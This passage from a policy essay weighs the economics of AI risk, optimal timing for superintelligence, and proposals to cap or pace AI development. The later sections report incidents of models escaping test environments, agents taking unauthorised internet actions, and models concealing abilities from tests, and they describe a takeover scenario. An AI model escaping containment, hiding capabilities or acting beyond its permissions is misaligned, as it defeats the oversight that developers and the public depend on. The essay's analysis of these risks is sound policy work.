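Stopping AI is perfectly safe in Jones's first model because nothing else can kill everyone. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider a world that is already dangerous. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs an AI-focused investment fund, so he has a financial interest in AI's growth.

By one estimate, the chance of a man-made catastrophe is now about 0.1 percent a year. If technology stopped advancing and the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. To survive for long, humanity has to make the world safer, and faster progress would shorten the time it spends in danger.

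Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect societies to spend more on safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to people and their future becomes more valuable. Poor societies need their income for other things, so the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls. In a simulation with a curvature of 1.5, it peaks around 2049, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. With the same curvature, the best choice under Jones's formula is to use AI for about eight years, at a total risk of 8 percent.

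The benefit of faster progress depends on two conditions that AI may not meet. First, safety measures must advance along with the dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which they do not, and speeding up the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. Second, the danger must come from living with a technology rather than from first trying it. If superintelligence is a single gamble, as MIRI believes, going faster only brings the gamble forward, while stopping beforehand avoids it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in a 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high.

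AI might also reduce other dangers directly, for example by speeding up vaccine development or helping governments avoid wars. If it halved the yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the benefit over a century would justify a one-time risk of about 5 percent from AI itself, assuming survival were all that mattered. Dangers of this size are a reason to build safe AI eventually, but a weak reason to hurry, because waiting ten years would lower the chance of survival by only about half a percentage point. The delay would be worthwhile if it made AI safer by more than that.

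In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to stay alive should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore lead them to launch AGI sooner, and would not always reduce the total risk.

### Adopting AI while learning about it

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, and his student Todd Lensman study a disaster that people survive. They divide the economy into sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to stop using it.

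Each year without a disaster gives people reason to think the technology is less likely to be harmful. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, and that a harmful technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8 percent, and after twenty to about 3 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the others as confidence grows. Adoption is therefore slow at first and speeds up later.

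Their most surprising result is that a technology's faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that a more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong. If its benefits keep growing quickly, people also lose relatively little by starting a few years late. The result holds only when the possible damage is large, and in the first years faster growth can still justify faster adoption.

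Companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors, because a use that harms democracy, such as spreading disinformation, can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that vary by sector. If that is impractical, governments could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

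In their model, people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed no matter how little they use it. Gans (2024) points out that if people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, faster adoption may be better, especially if it can be undone. The early recombinant DNA experiments support his argument, but it does not apply to a disaster that nobody survives.

### The deaths that delay would cost

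The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew wide attention to the dangers of AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom (2026) now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today could gain from accepting very high risks. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die.

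He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would increase life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the speed at which research reduces the risk. By his formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*). After that, deaths from ordinary causes during another year of waiting would outweigh the gain in safety.

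If AI starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch it after about nine years, when the risk is still about 19 percent. If research halves the risk each year, they should launch after roughly four years, at about 3 percent. Very slow research also shortens the wait, because there is less to gain by waiting.

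Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, or who value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Both attitudes usually lengthen the best delay, but rarely to many decades. The prospect of a much better life shortens it.

In a more detailed version, he separates the time needed to develop the system from the pause before its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest soon after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore advises developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. Safety tests would help people decide when to end the pause, although the tests he imagines could not reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

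This advice depends on people being willing to stop when the system is most valuable, and on the unfinished system being safe to study. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful developers. He also says that his models alone do not support any particular policy.

### Future generations and consent

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to consider future generations too, but left this for later work that "might never get done". In a 2003 paper, he had argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. If humanity could last a million years, a delay of a century would use up one ten-thousandth of that time, so reducing the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would be enough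 to justify it.

Giving more weight to future generations can justify either less risk or more. When Jones does so, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, with a curvature of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too. Jones is again comparing AI with never having the cures, though a generation that waits for safer AI can still pass them on to its descendants.

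Neither Jones nor Bostrom gives extra weight to the end of humanity itself. In Jones's models, losing 10 percent of the population is as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, and he notes that many people would disagree. Bostrom's 97 percent risk could likewise describe a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest very long lives, which few people would consider a success.

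A patient can also refuse surgery, but the public has no such choice about superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom objects that the head of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone over whether Haggstrom, who is 58, lives to be 65. Bostrom could reply that a ban would also take the choice away from other people, including patients who would rather take the risk than die waiting for a cure. But a patient can take an experimental drug without endangering anyone else, while launching superintelligence would endanger even those who objected. Lack of consent is therefore a stronger objection to launching than to waiting.

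People would also disagree about the right stopping point. With Jones's figures and a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the average should want to use AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should want to stop at once. Bostrom similarly expects the old, the sick and the poor to benefit from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait.

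Poor people gain from AI only if they receive a share of the growth. If a worker's income rose by 2 percent a year while owners of AI companies received most of the remaining gains, the worker should reject a yearly risk of 1 percent. A developer who expects to become extremely rich may judge the same risk acceptable.

### Experts' estimates

In Jones's model, people with logarithmic utility should continue with AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent, but stop at once if it is 2 percent. Jones calls both figures "completely made up", and surveys of experts do not narrow the range much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, was 0.38 percent.

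In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* cites a median of 10 percent from a 2022 survey. Both surveys predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so opinions may have changed. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent and the estimate of 90 percent or more from MIRI's research leaders are higher than most of these medians.

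The table treats each estimate as the risk of launching superintelligence today. The second and third columns use Jones's second model with 10 percent growth and a curvature of 2. The last two use Bostrom's basic formula.

| Estimated risk | Worth it for growth alone? | Worth it if AI also halves deaths? | Best delay if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Best delay if it cuts the risk by 50% a year |
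|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| 3% (AI specialists) | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| 5% (AI researchers) | No, narrowly | Yes | None | 7 months |
| 10% (AI researchers, other wording) | No | Yes | None | 19 months |
| 20% (Hinton's upper figure) | No | Yes | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 90% (MIRI's lower limit) | No | No | 15 years | 4.7 years |

For risk estimates between 5 and 20 percent, the answer depends on whether AI would save lives as well as make people richer. Someone who accepts MIRI's estimate should refuse to launch AI now in both of Jones's cases. By Bostrom's formula, the same person should still be willing to launch it within about 15 years if safety research makes steady progress. MIRI doubts that ordinary safety research would make steady progress.

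The survey answers also fit the models poorly. Some include outcomes in which people survive but lose control, and the answers describe what experts expect to happen, including any precautions people take, rather than the risk of launching a system today. The timing of the danger matters too. With a curvature of 2, a 5 percent risk on the day of launch is slightly more than growth alone would justify. Spread evenly over a century, the same risk is about 0.05 percent a year, and by Jones's first formula people should continue for about 33 years.

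## Could a ceiling for AI be located and kept?

Nobody can yet say where a ceiling for AI lies, so most proposals limit something easier to measure, such as the computation used to train a model. Inspectors can check computation before training starts, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the finished model will be. Developers can judge the danger better by testing the model's abilities, which they can do only once the model exists. AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, mostly for weeks at a time and mostly after accidents.

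### Limits on computation

Aguirre, the physicist who favours narrower AI, wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI with only one or two of these properties can be very useful and remain under control. None of the three has an agreed scale, so in practice his plan depends on caps on computation. Governments would ban training a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations or running one at more than 10^20 operations a second. Chips would enforce the caps with built-in security like that of modern phones. Developers of systems with all three properties would also have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful.

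Autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add later. A customer can take a general, intelligent model that normally waits for instructions and connect it to software that lets it act alone. The model could therefore pass inspection and later become part of the kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent.

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI proposed a limit a thousand times lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, including some whose training exceeded the limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues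 chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10^15 operations a second, a secret cluster of 16 could reach the 10^22 limit in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A hundred such clusters working together over the internet could reach 10^24 in a week if linking them did not slow them down. Linking does slow them down at present, but companies keep publishing better methods.

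The United States and China would lead the agreement, because neither could gain much time by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The halt might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, could expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and might give authoritarian governments new opportunities. They think racing to superintelligence is worse, but admit that governments are not yet willing to sign one.

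### A cap that loosens by itself

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then after three years a fixed cap on computation would allow abilities that once required 27 times the cap (3 × 3 × 3). Estimates of the actual yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

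| Years after the cap takes effect | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 10 times | 60 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 100 times | 3,600 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 1,000 times | 216,000 times |

Even at the slowest of these rates, governments would have to cut the 10^24 limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 within three years to keep it equally strict. If they left both of the draft's limits unchanged, in a little over four years anyone could, without asking permission, train a model as capable as those that need 10^24 operations today. At sixtyfold a year, this would take just over one year. Such rapid progress may not last, but if it does, the cap would have to cover ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps a single home computer.

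Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training. If restrictions slowed the improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, three years of progress would weaken the cap by a factor of 1.7 instead of 27. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Barnett, also one of the draft's four authors, thinks this might work because few people can advance the most capable AI, and a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. Restricting research would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

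Some loosening would be harmless if defences improved at the same rate, but a cap on computation loosens as fast as AI research advances, whether or not defences improve.

### Limits on what AI can do

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The statement concerns the outcome that people fear most, but it offers no test for when a developer is about to reach it. A developer could discover only after training a model that it was superintelligent. The ban might also permit AI that can automate AI research, which could build a superintelligent system without being superintelligent itself.

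AI companies set their limits lower and test for particular abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, has two main levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. For hacking, Critical roughly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The tests can miss an ability that nobody thought to test for or that the model conceals. OpenAI also writes the rules, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

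On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits tied to a different measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached some concrete goal in understanding and monitoring AI (The Standard, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*).

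OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37 percent, and 0.69 means about 50 percent. On OpenAI's main test, which uses its own unpublished code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which. These figures are from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

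Developers can often predict perplexity from smaller training runs before training the full model, which gives it a clear advantage over tests of abilities. But companies can't yet compare their scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 800 on the logarithmic scale, a model that divides it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80 and one that divides it into 1,200 scores 0.67. The second would seem to have passed Pachocki's danger zone even though it predicts the passage no better than the first.

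Developers could correct for this by dividing the error by the number of characters instead. A harder problem, which Pachocki himself points out, is that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer while its perplexity stays the same. A company could therefore respect the limit and still increase the danger. No other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal when he made it.

The table compares the proposals.

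| Proposal | What people would measure | Level | What could slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | Computation for training and for running a model | 10^27 operations in training, 10^20 a second in use | Models that do more with less computation |
| Aguirre's target | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | The best humans | Models that customers make autonomous later |
| Draft agreement | Computation for training, and the size of chip clusters | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval above 10^22, 16 H100 chips | Better training methods, and small clusters working together in secret |
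| 2025 statement | Nothing specific | Superintelligence | AI that could build a superintelligence |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking | High and Critical | Abilities that nobody tests or that a model hides |
| Pachocki's limits | Accuracy in predicting text | Not yet fixed | Gains from longer reasoning |

### When companies reached their thresholds

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, before it had to act on it. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Companies are most likely to neglect safety in a close race, so the new condition removed the promise where it was most needed. Anthropic could answer that pausing alone in a close race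 would mainly hand the lead to a less careful competitor.

That summer, an OpenAI model reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at that level, and it paused internal work on the model except where the work met stricter controls, according to Reuters. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began to release Astra two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

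The threshold worked in that OpenAI added safeguards, but it did not act as a ceiling, since the company still finished and sold the model. Restricted access protects the public only while OpenAI keeps control of Astra, because anyone who stole the model could try to remove the restrictions.

Accidents led to longer interruptions. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios put the pause at two weeks. Anthropic then temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September OpenAI delayed training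 its most powerful models after one of them got around its safeguards and onto the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

These pauses show that companies will give up some speed when a failure is recent and obvious, but not that a company would stop because of a test result alone, or for as long as safety required. Each company also decided for itself when to resume.

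Both companies said they meant to slow down rather than stop, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted that they kept releasing frontier models that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Speed limits

Amodei thinks AI companies should slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

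He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults that matter. Current models deceive and cheat in ways that researchers can study. He believes this research could greatly reduce the danger if a slowdown gained even a year or two before AI reached critical abilities. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

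In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei called for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, lists his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
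- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- After a large advance, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and officials could extend the wait.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities, and officials could stop the training or use of models that failed to meet them.

The waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement without anyone having to know where the ceiling is. If each generation had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, a year could have no more than about four successive generations, however fast they worked. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying on its own models would allow 26. A 14-day wait would hardly affect development now, but it would matter if AI could produce a new generation every few weeks. A company could still use its older models during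 the wait, so the limit would slow research without stopping it.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It is therefore a better sign of restraint than the summer's pauses, though smaller research projects continued and will recover part of the lost time.

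Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports building smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This limit would be a ceiling rather than a waiting period. Lotz describes the limits as evolving, so developers could raise them over time.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September that AI companies should not regulate themselves, least of all the one that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei now largely agrees that voluntary measures are not enough, so he wants laws, but the companies' proposals would still shape those laws.

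The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would have much force. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. Outside evaluators have had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. Thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support a pause if every relevant country joined it, which Amodei leaves open. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Having every relevant country join would remove only the first of these reasons.

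### How AI compares with technologies people restrained

The table applies the six features that helped past restraint to AI at the end of 2026.

| Feature | AI | Favours restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models | Yes, for now |
| Visible violations | Large groups of chips are hard to hide, but a trained model can run on a few | Partly |
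| Available substitutes | Narrower AI can provide some of the benefits | Partly |
| Low military value | Armies want AI, and each side fears that the other will get ahead | No |
| Public revulsion | Many people want limits, but many also use AI | Partly |
| No profitable products along the way | Each generation already earns money | No |

Profit is the strongest reason to doubt that a ceiling for AI would be kept. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its new shareholders expect a return, and many will want better models. Nobody had invested comparable sums in human cloning or mirror bacteria, and the makers of CFCs had a replacement to sell.

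Rivalry makes a ceiling harder to keep. If an American pause gains only about six months, every company and government can argue that its restraint would achieve little. AI also has so many uses that a limit would affect doctors and teachers as well as armies, and each group could ask for an exemption. The general abilities that make an AI system useful in research can also make it dangerous, so a ban as narrow as the one on blinding lasers would be hard to write.

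The best reason for optimism is that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and a few factories make nearly all of them. Governments could therefore watch the chips, which is easier than watching software. The companies training these models are also few enough for their leaders to negotiate in one room, and two of the most important now say they want common limits.

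Public support is harder to judge. Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities want slower, more careful development and do not want AI that is smarter than humans. The 2025 statement is weaker evidence, since its tens of thousands of signatures do not show what share of the public agrees. People who support slower development also may not accept higher prices or the loss of a useful product. Politicians are still responding. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions.

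The favourable features mostly make a limit easier to enforce, while profit and military value make people less willing to agree to one. Enforcement could become harder before people are willing to agree.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett describes 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later. He considers four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The last group consists of better training methods, new kinds of AI that need far less computation, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor.

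Once a model above the ceiling exists, the ceiling is much harder to enforce, even if the developer keeps the model private. Training may take 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The numbers that make up a leading openly released model take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every small group of chips that could run the model, not only the large groups that could train it.

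The spread of chips would make that harder. Smugglers leave no sales records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips in secret. Politics could also remove the option. People may come to depend on AI at work and at home, companies may use their growing wealth to lobby against limits, and a war between the United States and China would rule out mutual inspection.

Barnett sees no clear warning sign before these changes become irreversible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He therefore recommends acting early, with measures that governments would lose little by adopting if they never needed them. New chips would have to report their location in order to work. Governments would stop the machines that make advanced chips from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspections. Small buyers would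 rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, any incidents and their stocks of chips.

This is a weaker demand than a halt, and someone who thinks AI is still far below its ceiling could accept it. The main drawback is that it would concentrate computing power in a few large companies and give governments a new means of surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor fear a similar result from limits on who can have AI. Governments could reduce that danger by making the inspectors accountable to courts and legislatures, though a treaty with China would have to work without shared courts.

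The START treaties are a precedent for international inspection. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those inspectors counted missiles and bombers, which are much harder to copy than software. The United States and China have so far taken only a small step towards something similar for AI. In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents.
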